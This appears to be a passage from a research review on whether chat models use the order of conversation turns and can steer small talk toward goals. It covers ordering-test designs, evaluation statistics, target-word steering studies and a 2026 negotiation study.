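A chat model could learn to write good replies without learning much about the order of turns, and early studies suggested that this often happened. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, trained small models on normal dialogues and then disrupted the history at test time. They measured the effect on perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the real reply. A perplexity of 30 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 30 equally likely options. The results on DailyDialog were:

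| Model | Normal perplexity | History shuffled | History reversed | Only the last utterance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 32.90 | +3.35 | +4.04 | +1.70 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 29.65 | +2.54 | +3.31 | +4.76 |
| Transformer | 28.73 | +0.82 | +1.25 | +3.28 |

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, while a transformer, the design behind today's language models, can draw on all of it at once. Removing the earlier utterances harmed the transformer four times as much as putting them in the wrong order. It made some use of their content but hardly any of their order.

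In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) instead shuffled the training dialogues and tested the models on dialogues in their normal order. They report an average increase in perplexity of less than 2 points and treat it as minor. But the six comparisons in their tables average 2.15 points, ranging from 1.5 to 3.1, and the largest increase, from 16.5 to 19.6, is not obviously negligible. Still, on eight tests of conversational skills, such as recognising what a speaker wants, models trained on shuffled dialogues had average scores within 2 points of those trained on unshuffled ones.

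Larger models with more training usually assigned lower probabilities to shuffled dialogues, but they were less sensitive to the order of the history when predicting the next utterance. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) tested GPT-2 and DialoGPT on 967 chit-chat dialogues. When they shuffled all the utterances, GPT-2 gave the shuffled version a lower probability than the original in 96% of cases and DialoGPT did in 86%. When they shuffled only the utterances before the last one, GPT-2 gave the last utterance a higher probability after the true order in 72% of cases and DialoGPT did in 55%, where chance is 50%.

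This DialoGPT was a smaller version of the model that wrote the candidates in Erker and colleagues' reply-ranking test. If the larger model behaved similarly, the order of the history had little effect on the candidates. But Beyer and colleagues also found shuffled histories that led naturally to the last utterance, so some of the apparent failures may have been reasonable.

These older studies tested models with at most 345 million parameters, so their results may not hold for current systems. Researchers have since studied the content of the dialogue history more than its order. The most direct recent evidence on order is in an appendix to *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026). Reordering the turns in synthetic dialogues changed 8.5% to 18.5% of the answers from Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash under exact-match scoring. The paper leaves this out of its main results because the dialogue tests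 used different scoring methods. The tests also concerned factual answers, so they are weak evidence about small talk.

*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a modern counterpart to training on shuffled dialogues. Reordering the turns mainly harmed consistency in dialogues whose later turns depended strongly on earlier ones. The models got worse at staying connected to things already mentioned, but introduced new things at about the same rate. A model might therefore seem unaffected by turn order in loosely connected small talk but still depend on it in a conversation that keeps returning to the same people and events.

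Language models used as judges didn't reliably detect when a dialogue's turns were out of order either, at least in 2023. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT lowered its coherence rating for 53.5% of shuffled dialogues, and three open models never did. A researcher who uses such a judge to rate whole conversations could miss the kind of structure that planning should produce.

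Current models can also often reply well without most of the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three open models on real conversations between people and chatbots. The models often replied as well with only the latest exchange as with the whole conversation, partly because 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own. But their replies were much worse when they saw only the current message.

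In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect was large in some conversations. Among 237 in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, replacing a single earlier reply improved the result in 63.7%. These conversations involved tasks such as coding and mathematics, where an early mistake can spoil the final answer. In small talk, a model may need its earlier turns even less to produce an acceptable reply.

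## How should the ordering test be run on a present-day chat model?

Erker and colleagues ran the ordering test on embeddings, so their results don't show how a chat model would do. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which language models put the turns of a conversation in order. The closest work tests ordering on other kinds of text. *BeDiscovER* tests sentence ordering in abstracts, stories and film plots, but its dialogue task is to identify which turns respond to which. In *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, Anika and Miah (2025) had models put shuffled recipe steps back in order. The design below is therefore a proposal based on the known weaknesses of the published test, not an established protocol.

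### Choosing conversations and goals

The conversations have to be new to the model. DailyDialog has been public since 2017, so a present-day model may well have been trained on it. The safest option is to record new chats between volunteers and keep them unpublished until after the test. Conversations published after the model's training data ends would also work. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) provides over 30,000 turns in hundreds of new conversations. But professional scriptwriters wrote the conversations, which concern tasks such as maths tutoring and trip planning, so they would suit a trial run better than a test of small talk.

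Outside researchers usually can't check whether a conversation was in a chat model's training data, so they have to rely on the conversation being new. They can still remove duplicates within the test set so that the same evidence isn't counted twice. To remove duplicates, Wen and colleagues compare whole dialogues by the share of words they have in common, remove any dialogue that is too similar to another, keep the one it most resembles, and repeat until no such pairs remain. They then split the data into training and test sets. On DailyDialog, this reduced the training samples from 76,052 to about 60,000, with a test set of about the original size.

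The next step is to drop goals that nobody could put in order. To find them, the researcher can show readers the whole conversation with the three goals cut out and ask them to put the goals back. In the kitchen conversation, "Norway" fits only after "Where would you like to go?" If readers can't place a remark like "oh, okay", the researcher can fairly drop the item. This check is better than keeping only the items that people order correctly from the history and the three goals, which would favour goals with strong cues, such as a greeting and a goodbye, and so inflate the scores.

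The positions of the goals should also stay the same when the distance changes. Suppose every conversation has at least 13 turns and the goals are turns 9, 11 and 13. The history can then be any of three four-turn windows:

| History | Gap before the first goal |
|---|---|
| Turns 5 to 8 | None |
| Turns 3 to 6 | 2 turns |
| Turns 1 to 4 | 4 turns |

All three settings use the same conversations and goals, so differences in conversations or goals can't explain a fall in accuracy. As in the published test, one speaker says all the goals. But the windows differ in content, since only the earliest includes the greetings.

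### Asking the model to choose an order

The simplest method is a forced choice. The model reads the history and the three goals, each labeled with an arbitrary letter, and picks one of the six possible orders. A random guess is right 16.7% of the time. This method is stricter than the published first-of-five score, which left out the reverse order.

The researcher has to shuffle the letters, the order of the goals and the list of answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* audits models whose answers change when someone rearranges parts of the input whose order shouldn't matter. One precaution is to present each item six times, once with the goals in each possible order. A model that always copied the order it saw would then be right exactly one time in six, which is chance level.

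The score can also depend on how much the model reasons. GPT-5-mini scored 75.7% on the stories in *BeDiscovER* at its high reasoning setting, but only 68.3% at its low one. A chat model that reasons at length could try to reconstruct the missing replies before it answers, which the embedding scorers couldn't do. It makes sense to test the model with and without lengthy reasoning and report the two scores separately.

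Getting the order exactly right is hard, so a partial score is useful too. Kendall's tau, a common measure, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. With three goals there are three pairs. The true order ABC scores 1, ACB scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, CAB scores −0.33 and the reverse scores −1. Random guessing averages 0. Two models that get the exact order equally often can have quite different tau scores if one of them often reverses the whole conversation.

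A high score on the forced choice would be evidence that human conversations have a predictable order and that the chat model has learned some of it. But the model is judging a finished conversation between other people, so the score doesn't show that the model can steer a conversation itself.

### Comparing the model's probabilities

The researcher can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each order and take the most probable one as its answer, as Laban and colleagues did with complete documents. The ordering test is harder than theirs because it omits the other person's turns.

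Without those turns, one person would say "I have two weeks in August and nothing booked" and then "Norway." The model may assign this a low probability even if it has learned how such conversations usually go. A placeholder such as "reply missing" marks the gap, but it is also unlike the conversations the model was trained on.

The principled solution is to average over the replies that could have filled the gap. If *h* is the history and A and B are goals two turns apart, the probability of B can be estimated as:

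P(B | *h*, A) ≈ (1/*M*) Σ P(B | *h*, A, *mⱼ*), summed over *M* sampled replies *m*₁ to *m_M*

The model generates the *M* replies itself. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) covers the general problem of querying such a model about events several steps ahead. An exact answer has to account for every sequence that could come in between. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible strings of 15 tokens, which is about the length of one DailyDialog utterance. The researcher therefore has to estimate the answer, and sampling is a simple way to do so.

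Sampling can easily miss the replies that matter. Suppose the model asks where the person would like to go in 5% of its replies to the remark about August. "Norway" has a probability of 0.01 after that question and practically zero after anything else, so the true average is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. More than a third of batches of 20 replies would not contain the question and would give an estimate close to zero. The researcher would need hundreds of replies for each link, and would also have to sample replies to fill any gap before the first goal.

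Raw probabilities also favour generic remarks. *System X* (2026) had a model pick out an agent's real reply in a customer-service chat from 100 candidates, and raw probability strongly favoured lines like "is there anything else I can help you with?" The paper corrected for this by subtracting each candidate's log-probability after an empty conversation, so that a candidate scored well only if the conversation made it more likely than usual.

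This correction matters if the model has to pick only the next goal. Suppose "oh, okay" has a probability of 0.01 after the history and 0.02 after an empty conversation, while the remark about August has a probability of one in a trillion after the history and one in a quadrillion after an empty conversation. "Oh, okay" has the higher raw probability. But the history has made it half as likely and the August remark a thousand times more likely, so the August remark gets the higher corrected score. The correction makes no difference for complete orders, because all six contain the same three utterances and it subtracts the same total from each.

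A chat model's training can also distort its probabilities. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained models to predict what a person would say next. When a judge model's ratings were the reward, the ratings rose, but the probability that the trained models gave to the real human replies fell, and it fell further when they could think before answering. Developers tune chat models on ratings too, so a chat model might have learned how human conversations unfold and still assign them low probabilities. Testing the same model before and after its chat training would help show whether this had happened. That requires access to both versions, and many commercial services don't provide probabilities for text that the user supplies.

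Like the forced choice, this method tests whether conversations are predictable and whether the model has learned their order. But here the model gets no instruction to sort anything, so a good score would be better evidence that its ordinary predictions reflect the order of turns.

### Letting the model continue the conversation

The researcher can also hide the goals from the model, have it continue the conversation many times, and record which goal each continuation reaches first. If most continuations that reach a goal reach the August remark before Norway or the fjords, the model's own conversations match the human one in this respect.

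*Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) gave a model the first two or four turns of a conversation and had it write the rest. A classifier then used the continuation to predict whether the real conversation would derail. With these short histories, the generated turns improved accuracy by only about 1%. The model also ended conversations early, writing a median of three more turns when given two. With a gap of four turns, a continuation that short would end before the first goal was due, so the researcher should set the number of turns in advance.

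A continuation will almost never contain a goal's exact words, so a person or a judge model has to decide whether it expresses the same thing. That decision can greatly affect the results. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* reports that reordering the turns changed at most 18.5% of answers on synthetic dialogues, as measured by exact matching. On other dialogue tests, judge models detected content changes in 50% to 85% of cases, depending on the judge and the model being tested. Testers should therefore define what counts as reaching a goal before running the test, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

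Many continuations won't reach any of the three goals. If only 2% reach one, 1,000 continuations give 20 usable results, and a single item could require several thousand continuations. The share that reach no goal should be reported with the score, because a model could do well on a few easy cases and miss the rest.

The model also has to write both people's turns, which chat assistants tend not to do convincingly. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) had models play the user in conversations with an AI assistant. For a conversation to pass as natural, only one of three detectors had to take the user's turns for human writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's conversations passed 10.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a model that they trained specially. A simulator for small talk would need its own training data, since people talk differently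 to assistants than to friends.

This method tests whether the model has learned how conversations unfold well enough to reproduce their course. A purely reactive model could do the same, so the method doesn't show unprompted planning. It also measures how often the model reaches a goal it wasn't given, which is the baseline for any test of steering.

| Method | What the model does | Main difficulty | What a good score supports |
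|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of six orders | Sensitive to wording, layout and amount of reasoning | Conversations have a predictable order, and the model can recognise it |
| Probability | Assigns a probability to each order | The turns between goals are missing | The same, without asking the model to sort |
| Continuations | Writes the rest of the conversation | Few continuations reach a goal, and someone has to judge which do | The model's own conversations follow a similar course |

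The forced choice is the most practical place to start because it works with any chat model and needs the fewest samples. The other two are worth running on a smaller set to see whether they give similar results.

### Context gain

To find out whether the opening of the conversation helped, the researcher must compare these scores across three conditions. The model gets each item with its true history, with no history, and with a history from another conversation. The foreign history should match the true one in length and position, and ideally in topic. Context gain is the model's accuracy with the true history minus its accuracy with the foreign one.

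Suppose a chat model gets these scores on the forced choice (the figures are invented):

| History | True order chosen from six |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| From another conversation | 55% |
| True | 62% |

The context gain is 62 − 55 = 7 points. With no history, the model already scores 37 points above chance, so most of the score comes from general knowledge of order. For example, the model may have learned that people usually mention free time before a destination, whoever is talking.

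Models have such knowledge in other areas. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), GPT-5-mini received only the shuffled steps of 345 business processes, with no history to work from. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs of steps in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and restored 24% of the processes exactly.

The foreign history is a better baseline than an empty one because it keeps the prompt's length and format the same. But it can exaggerate the benefit of the true history. If accuracy with the foreign history were 48% instead of 55%, the context gain would be 14 points, even though the true history was only 8 points better than none. Detecting this requires the scores with the true, foreign and empty histories.

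Two further checks would show whether the procedure works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison with no true difference and others with a known difference. In the ordering test, two sets of foreign histories should give nearly the same result. The gain should be large on items written so that the history gives the order away, such as "Let me tell you about the holiday, and then I need to ask you about the car."

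A positive context gain would be evidence that the early turns contain information about the order of later ones and that the model can use it. It would not show that the model could have predicted those later turns, because the model sees all three goals before it answers. Some of the gain could also come from simple facts in the history, such as which speaker is the customer.

### A human baseline

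People should take the forced-choice version under the same three conditions. Each person should see a given set of goals only once, because someone who has read the true history can't forget it. Anyone who filtered the items should be excluded, because otherwise the test would include only items that its own human participants had found possible.

Laban and colleagues show that a modest study can be informative. Their readers judged 100 news articles at each of five levels of difficulty, with at least two readers per article. The readers' agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Low agreement on the dialogue test would suggest that many of the orders were still debatable. *BeDiscovER* had no human scores for its exact tasks, so it used agreement between earlier annotators, which its researchers acknowledge is an imperfect substitute.

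Human scores are a point of comparison, and if a chat model beat people at ordering goals, that wouldn't necessarily mean the test was faulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were better than people at predicting who would speak next in a meeting, even without sound or video.

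The human context gain may be more useful than the overall score. If the true history raised people's scores by 20 points and the model's by 7, the model would be missing available information. If it raised neither, the openings of these conversations probably contain little information about the order of what follows.

### How many conversations are enough?

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it typically differs, by chance, from the score on an unlimited supply of similar items. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy, this is 7 percentage points with 51 items and 2.5 with 385, the smallest and largest DailyDialog samples in the published test. A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

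This shortcut can fail on small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model got 50 of 51 items right, the shortcut would give a range of 94% to 102%, but a score can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, an alternative that held up well in the paper's simulations, gives about 90% to 99.7%.

Differences need much larger samples than single scores. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% under one condition and 55% under another, and the researcher tests each on a separate group of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about:

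*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That is over 3,100 conversations in total, but the researcher can use far fewer by testing both conditions on the same ones. Some goals are easier to order than others, whatever the history, so if the conditions are tested on different conversations, one may look better just because it got easier items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question when comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to comparing two histories.

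The invented example shows how much this helps. With 385 conversations, the results behind the 62% and 55% might look like this:

| | Right with foreign history | Wrong with foreign history |
|---|---|---|
| Right with true history | 193 | 46 |
| Wrong with true history | 19 | 127 |

The history changed the outcome in only 65 of the 385 conversations, improving it in 46 and worsening it in 19, for a net gain of 27 conversations, or 7 points. The paired standard error is about 2.1 points, so the context gain probably lies between 3 and 11 points. With two separate groups of 385 and the same scores, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and the range would run from just above zero to 14. With 51 conversations, the standard error would be nearly 6 points even with pairing, too large to establish a gain of 7.

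The saving depends on how often the two conditions give different results. If they differ on 15% of items, about 460 conversations are enough to tell 50% from 55%. If the two results on each item were unrelated, the researcher would again need about 1,560 conversations, though the same ones could serve for both conditions.

Repeating each question also helps, because a chat model may answer the same item differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation typically added more noise than the choice of questions did. Averaging over repeated answers can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. The forced choice already does some of this averaging, since it presents each item six times. With three conditions and six presentations, 385 conversations would require 6,930 answers.

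However, those 6,930 answers aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles the same problem by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. For the ordering test, the equivalent is to draw whole conversations at random many times, with all their answers, and measure how much the context gain varies. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

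### From recognising an order to steering

A simple way to test steering is to give the model one of two goals at random and see whether its early turns depend on which one it got.

Suppose the history is the remark about painting the kitchen. The model has to steer the conversation to foreign travel in half of the conversations and to cooking in the other half. The partner, a person or another model, doesn't know the goal. If the model plans for its goal, then before it says anything about travel or cooking, it might mention time off more often when the goal is travel, and takeaway food more often when the goal is cooking. If it only replies to the last message and brings up the goal abruptly later, its early turns should look the same in both cases.

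To measure the difference, the researcher can train a classifier on some of the conversations to guess the goal from the model's first two turns, then test it on conversations with new openings. An accuracy clearly above 50% would mean that those turns contain information about the goal. Gul and colleagues used a similar classifier to tell real users from simulated ones, and showed it only the users' turns because the assistant's style would have revealed the answer. In the steering test, the classifier should likewise see only the turns of the model under test.

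The number of turns has to be the same for both goals. If the researcher cut each conversation just before its goal came up, and cooking usually came up sooner, the classifier could identify the goal from the length alone. The researcher also has to leave out conversations that mention the goal within the first two turns, and should report how many there were, because a model that mentions its goal that early in 80% of conversations isn't steering well, even if the other 20% look subtle.

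The early turns could also differ between goals without helping the model reach them. For example, the model might become more cheerful when its goal is travel, which a classifier would detect but which might not make the conversation more likely to reach travel. To check this, a second copy of the model takes over after the early turns, with no goal and no knowledge of the original one. If these conversations reach travel 12% of the time after travel-directed openings and 4% after cooking-directed ones (again, invented figures), the early turns made travel more likely. Similarly, the conversations should reach cooking more often after cooking-directed openings.

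This check is necessary because a conversation can run smoothly without any plan behind it. In *MT-PingEval* (2026), a set of games in which the players hold private information, many dialogues moved neatly from question to answer, but the paper warns that this smoothness doesn't indicate effective planning of the whole task. Passing both parts of the two-goal test would show that a model can prepare for a goal it is given, but not that it sets goals of its own, since the researcher chose both goals.

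## Do chat models steer towards a goal or only reply turn by turn?

In a steering test, unlike in the reply-ranking test, the chat model's own replies determine where the conversation goes. The baseline is a reactive version of the same model, because conversations also turn to pets, food and holidays without steering.

### Reaching a target word

The task that Kishinami and colleagues proposed in 2022 includes such a baseline. The model writes both speakers' parts and has eight turns to mention its target word. A turn here seems to mean one utterance from each speaker, since a failed conversation in the paper has sixteen utterances. The researchers built the 1,000 pairs of openings and targets at random from a collection of chats, taking the openings from first utterances and the targets from later ones.

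The reactive version of Blender never received the target word, so its 2.4% success rate is how often small talk reached an arbitrary word by chance. Two other versions received subgoals, which are words meant to lead to the target.

The first of these chose a new subgoal after each turn. A separate component picked the next keyword from the conversation so far, and Blender wrote its reply around that keyword. This raised the success rate to 24.7%. The other version set its subgoals in advance by working backwards from the target through ConceptNet, a public network of linked concepts, until it found a word related to the opening line. In the conversation that ended with landscapes, the chain was "remember", "picture", "landscape". This version reached the target 42.5% of the time.

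A system that chooses one step at a time can get stuck before it reaches its target, as one of the failed conversations shows. An older system had the target "chase". Its keywords moved closer to the target in meaning, from "horrible" (similarity 0.20) through "people" and "money" to "catch" (0.54). It then found nothing closer and repeated the same sentence ten times until it ran out of turns. A chain built backwards from the target avoids this dead end because its last link is the target itself.

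The gap between 24.7% and 42.5% may not be due to planning alone. The version with subgoals set in advance generated conversations for 30 chains and kept the one to which Blender assigned the highest probability. The paper describes no such selection for the on-the-fly version. ConceptNet and a search procedure did the planning in the better version, so its score is evidence that Blender could follow a plan, but not that it could make one.

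### Why reaching the target isn't enough

DKRN, the most successful system in the study, reached the target 96.8% of the time. It is a retrieval model, which picks each reply from a stock of existing utterances instead of writing one. In one conversation where its target was "shirt", one speaker said they were doing OK and had mass that week, and the other replied that they had just finished sewing a new shirt. A retrieval model can reach many targets without planning, by picking a stored sentence that contains the target word.

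The human ratings of smoothness and likelihood, both on scales from 1 to 5, give a fuller picture:

| System | Subgoals | Target reached | Average turns when reached | Smoothness | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval model | None | 3.4% | 3.71 | 3.52 | 3.37 |
| DKRN (retrieval) | On the fly | 96.8% | 2.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| Blender | None | 2.4% | 5.04 | 3.99 | 3.90 |
| Blender | On the fly | 24.7% | 7.00 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
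| Blender | In advance | 42.5% | 6.29 | 4.05 | 3.90 |
| People | Their own | 100% | 3.50 | 4.11 | 3.89 |

Kishinami and colleagues describe a trade-off between reaching the target and sounding natural. DKRN was much less smooth than Blender, but most of that gap comes from the type of model. The reactive retrieval model scored only 3.52 for smoothness, so steering lowered DKRN's score by at most about a quarter of a point. Setting subgoals in advance did not visibly reduce Blender's smoothness.

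That last result may be too favourable, because a conversation can be smooth without reaching the target. The raters saw a random sample of 100 conversations from each system, and more than half of those from the best version of Blender would have missed the target. The paper doesn't give separate ratings for the successful conversations, which are the ones that matter for the trade-off.

People reached every target in a sample of 50 pairs, taking about half as many turns as Blender and getting similar ratings. In one example, the opening line is about disliking face-to-face conversation and the target is "vegetarian". The writer has the other speaker say they prefer texting. Next comes a complaint that people comment on your behaviour in person, and then the partner asks what they accused you of. The answer is being a vegetarian. The earlier lines lead to a question that the target can answer,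 which replies chosen only to fit the last message would do only by luck.

### What self-conversation leaves out

The human writer in that example also wrote the partner's convenient question, whereas a real partner might have changed the subject. Each model likewise wrote its own partner's lines.

The version of Blender with subgoals set in advance had a further advantage because it wrote both sides of the conversation until the subgoal word appeared, so both speakers helped to reach it. If a steering system says "You could use some time off" to a real person, that person may start talking about holidays, or may say that they can't afford one.

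Kishinami and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat self-conversation as a test of a prerequisite, since a model that can't lead itself to a topic probably can't lead anyone else there. They also wanted results that didn't depend on how cooperative the human partners were. But the two strategies might rank differently with a real partner. One unexpected answer may make a chain fixed in advance useless, whereas a system that chooses its next subgoal after every turn can respond to that answer.

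### Looking ahead with a simulated partner

One way to prepare for a partner's answers is to simulate them before speaking. Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019), in *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, did this with a small chat model. Beam search is a common method for choosing a reply, in which the software keeps several of the most probable word sequences as it writes and outputs the best one at the end. Their version extends the search over several turns:

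1. The chat model writes a set of candidate replies, typically ten.
2. A partner model writes ten answers to each candidate.
3. The software keeps the ten most probable of the 100 resulting two-utterance sequences.
4. It repeats the process for a set number of steps, then says the first utterance of the most probable sequence.

If *h* is the history, *r* a candidate reply and *f* a possible continuation of the conversation, the method looks for the reply with the highest score:

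score(*r*) = log P(*r* | *h*) + max log P(*f* | *h*, *r*), where the maximum is over all continuations *f*

The method has to take the maximum probability over all possible continuations. Their probabilities add up to 1 for every reply, so if the method summed them, the future would make no difference to the choice.

Suppose the remark about time off has a probability of 0.5, but people could answer it in so many ways that its most likely continuation has a probability of only 0.1. The question about the kitchen's colour has a probability of 0.3, and its most likely continuation has a probability of 0.4. Multiplying each pair gives 0.05 for the remark and 0.12 for the question, so the method chooses the question, whereas an ordinary search would have chosen the remark.

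The method looks ahead but has no goal. It favours replies that lead to a predictable conversation, regardless of where that conversation ends up. To steer towards a goal, a system would need to replace the second term with the chance of reaching a particular later point.

To test the method, people chatted with the model for at least five or six turns and rated its responses from 0 to 3. There were 50 conversations for each setting:

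| Look-ahead steps | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 1.86 |
| Human partner | 2.66 |

Widening the ordinary search for the next reply from ten candidates to 100, however, lowered the rating from 1.67 to 1.45, apparently because the top candidates were often short and generic. The drop at eight steps is unsurprising, since the training conversations averaged only 6.8 turns. Kulikov and colleagues call the improvement significant, but each rating has a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.19, so a difference of 0.31 is fairly weak evidence.

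It is also doubtful that the method worked by anticipating the partner. Each speaker had a short persona, such as someone with two dogs. With four steps, the rating was 1.98 when the partner model used the chat model's persona in place of the human's, 1.96 when it used the human's, and 1.87 when it had no persona. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that a confident partner model helps even when its information is wrong.

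In their worked example, the human asks whether the model likes a radio programme. Ordinary search produces "i love music! what kind of music do you like?", while search with one look-ahead step produces "i do. i like to dance." The second reply is better mainly because it answers the question. Looking ahead can therefore make a reply fit the last message better without steering the conversation towards a goal.

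### A large model with a target topic

Current models are much better at getting to a target. *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (Li, Li and Kong, 2026) used conversations in which one person had played a recommendation system and led another to a topic such as a song or a film. When prompted to play the system, Qwen-32B, a general language model, missed the target in only 3.8% of cases.

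The paper says that such models often achieve this by forcing the target abruptly. Its own much smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters, missed more targets but supposedly kept the conversation more natural. The English results on familiar targets don't all support this:

| Model | Target missed | Word overlap with human replies | Coherence according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, prompted | 3.80% | 26.47 | 4.91 |
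| LLaMA-3B, fine-tuned | 40.30% | 44.32 | 4.23 |
| The paper's 0.3B model | 19.77% | 44.87 | 4.41 |

It is unclear whether Qwen-32B's conversations were abrupt. The evidence that they were is based on word overlap, which measures how many words a reply shares with the original one. A natural reply in different words gets a low score, and a model trained on similar conversations has an advantage. The judge model, which rated coherence from 1 to 5, gave Qwen-32B the highest score. But the judge was also a Qwen model, and Li and colleagues say that it usually gives higher scores to longer replies, which prompted models tend to write. The human raters compared only the paper's own model with its base model.

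The 3.8% is also a poor measure of Qwen-32B's ability to plan, because the prompt gave it a keyword for each turn, such as an instruction to recommend a particular song. Another model predicted these keywords, scoring about 97 out of 100 for the topic. The published prompt has no field for the final target. Qwen-32B received a plan one step at a time and carried out each step, much as Blender did with its chain of words.

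Qwen-32B was not tested without the keyword in its prompt, so its reactive success rate is unknown. That rate might not be close to zero, because the prompt also included background facts related to the target. The task differs from the 2022 one in these and other ways, so the fall in the miss rate from 57.5% to 3.8% can't be read as a measure of progress.

The small model gives better evidence about looking ahead because the paper tested it with and without predicted keywords. Predicting keywords for the next three turns reduced missed targets from 25.29% to 19.77%. Predicting only two turns gave 23.00%, and predicting more than three didn't help further. These conversations change keyword about four times on average, so three turns cover a substantial part of the keyword changes leading to the target.

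### Pursuing a goal through negotiation

The most direct recent study, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash in 15,678 conversations. The models had to decide for themselves how to reach their goals as they haggled over second-hand goods, asked for charitable donations, gave emotional support, and played characters with private social goals. Another model played the conversation partner.

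Each model was tested under three conditions. In the first, it replied without reasoning. In the second, it reasoned before each reply, but its earlier reasoning was removed from its input at the next turn. In the third, it sent each message by calling a software tool, as it would to search a database, and received the partner's answer as the tool's result. In this condition, its earlier reasoning stayed in the input throughout the conversation.

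For the bargaining task, the main outcome was the buyer's margin. If the buyer's target price is *b*, the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's targets is *m*, and they agree on a price *p*, then:

margin = (*m* − *p*) / (*m* − *b*)

A margin of 0 means that the buyer and seller agreed on a price halfway between their targets, and 1 means that the buyer paid exactly the buyer's target price. Qwen's average margins under the three conditions were 0.40, 0.51 and 0.73, with failed negotiations counted as 0. If the buyer wants to pay $60 and the seller wants $100, those margins correspond to prices of $72, $69.80 and $65.40.

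The tool interface changed two things at once, since it kept the earlier reasoning and also altered the format of the conversation. Chen and colleagues therefore added a control for Qwen, in which the earlier reasoning stayed in the input of an ordinary chat. The results were:

| Outcome | Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning kept in ordinary chat | Tool interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
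| Buyer's margin | Qwen | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.38 | – | 0.51 |
| Social goal (out of 10) | Qwen | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| | DeepSeek | 8.02 | 8.09 | – | 8.41 |
| Donation (out of $2) | Qwen | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $0.67 | – | $0.69 |

Keeping the reasoning accounted for little of the improvement. It raised Qwen's margin by 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the full tool interface, and slightly lowered the social-goal score. With the tool interface, the models used 42% to 82% fewer reasoning tokens per decision than with ordinary reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from reasoning more at each turn either.

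The researchers suggest that the interface brings out habits from training on long tool-use tasks, where a model has to keep working towards a result over many steps. They didn't look inside the models to check this. If they are right, a test in the ordinary chat format could underestimate how well a model can steer, and steering well with tools would be weak evidence about how the same model behaves in small talk, where its partner's words arrive as ordinary messages.

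The model had the goal in its prompt in every condition, so none was fully reactive. Even without reasoning, Qwen's average margin was well above the midpoint. The study compares ways of pursuing a goal, so it can't show how much of the outcome was due to having one.

### Are low opening offers a sign of planning?

An opening offer is a good place to look for planning, because how well it works depends on what happens later. A buyer who offers less than they are willing to pay risks annoying the seller but leaves room to raise the offer.

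In one scenario, the buyer wanted an item for about $14. With the tool interface, the models opened below $14 in 10 of 30 conversations, compared with 2 of 30 with ordinary reasoning and none without reasoning. All ten ended in a sale at $14.50 to $16, while the two with ordinary reasoning ended without a deal.

However, Chen and colleagues chose this scenario because the tool interface had helped so much in it. The scenario was one of the two with the most consistent gains among 28 roles. Even there, two-thirds of the conversations with the tool interface didn't begin with a low offer.

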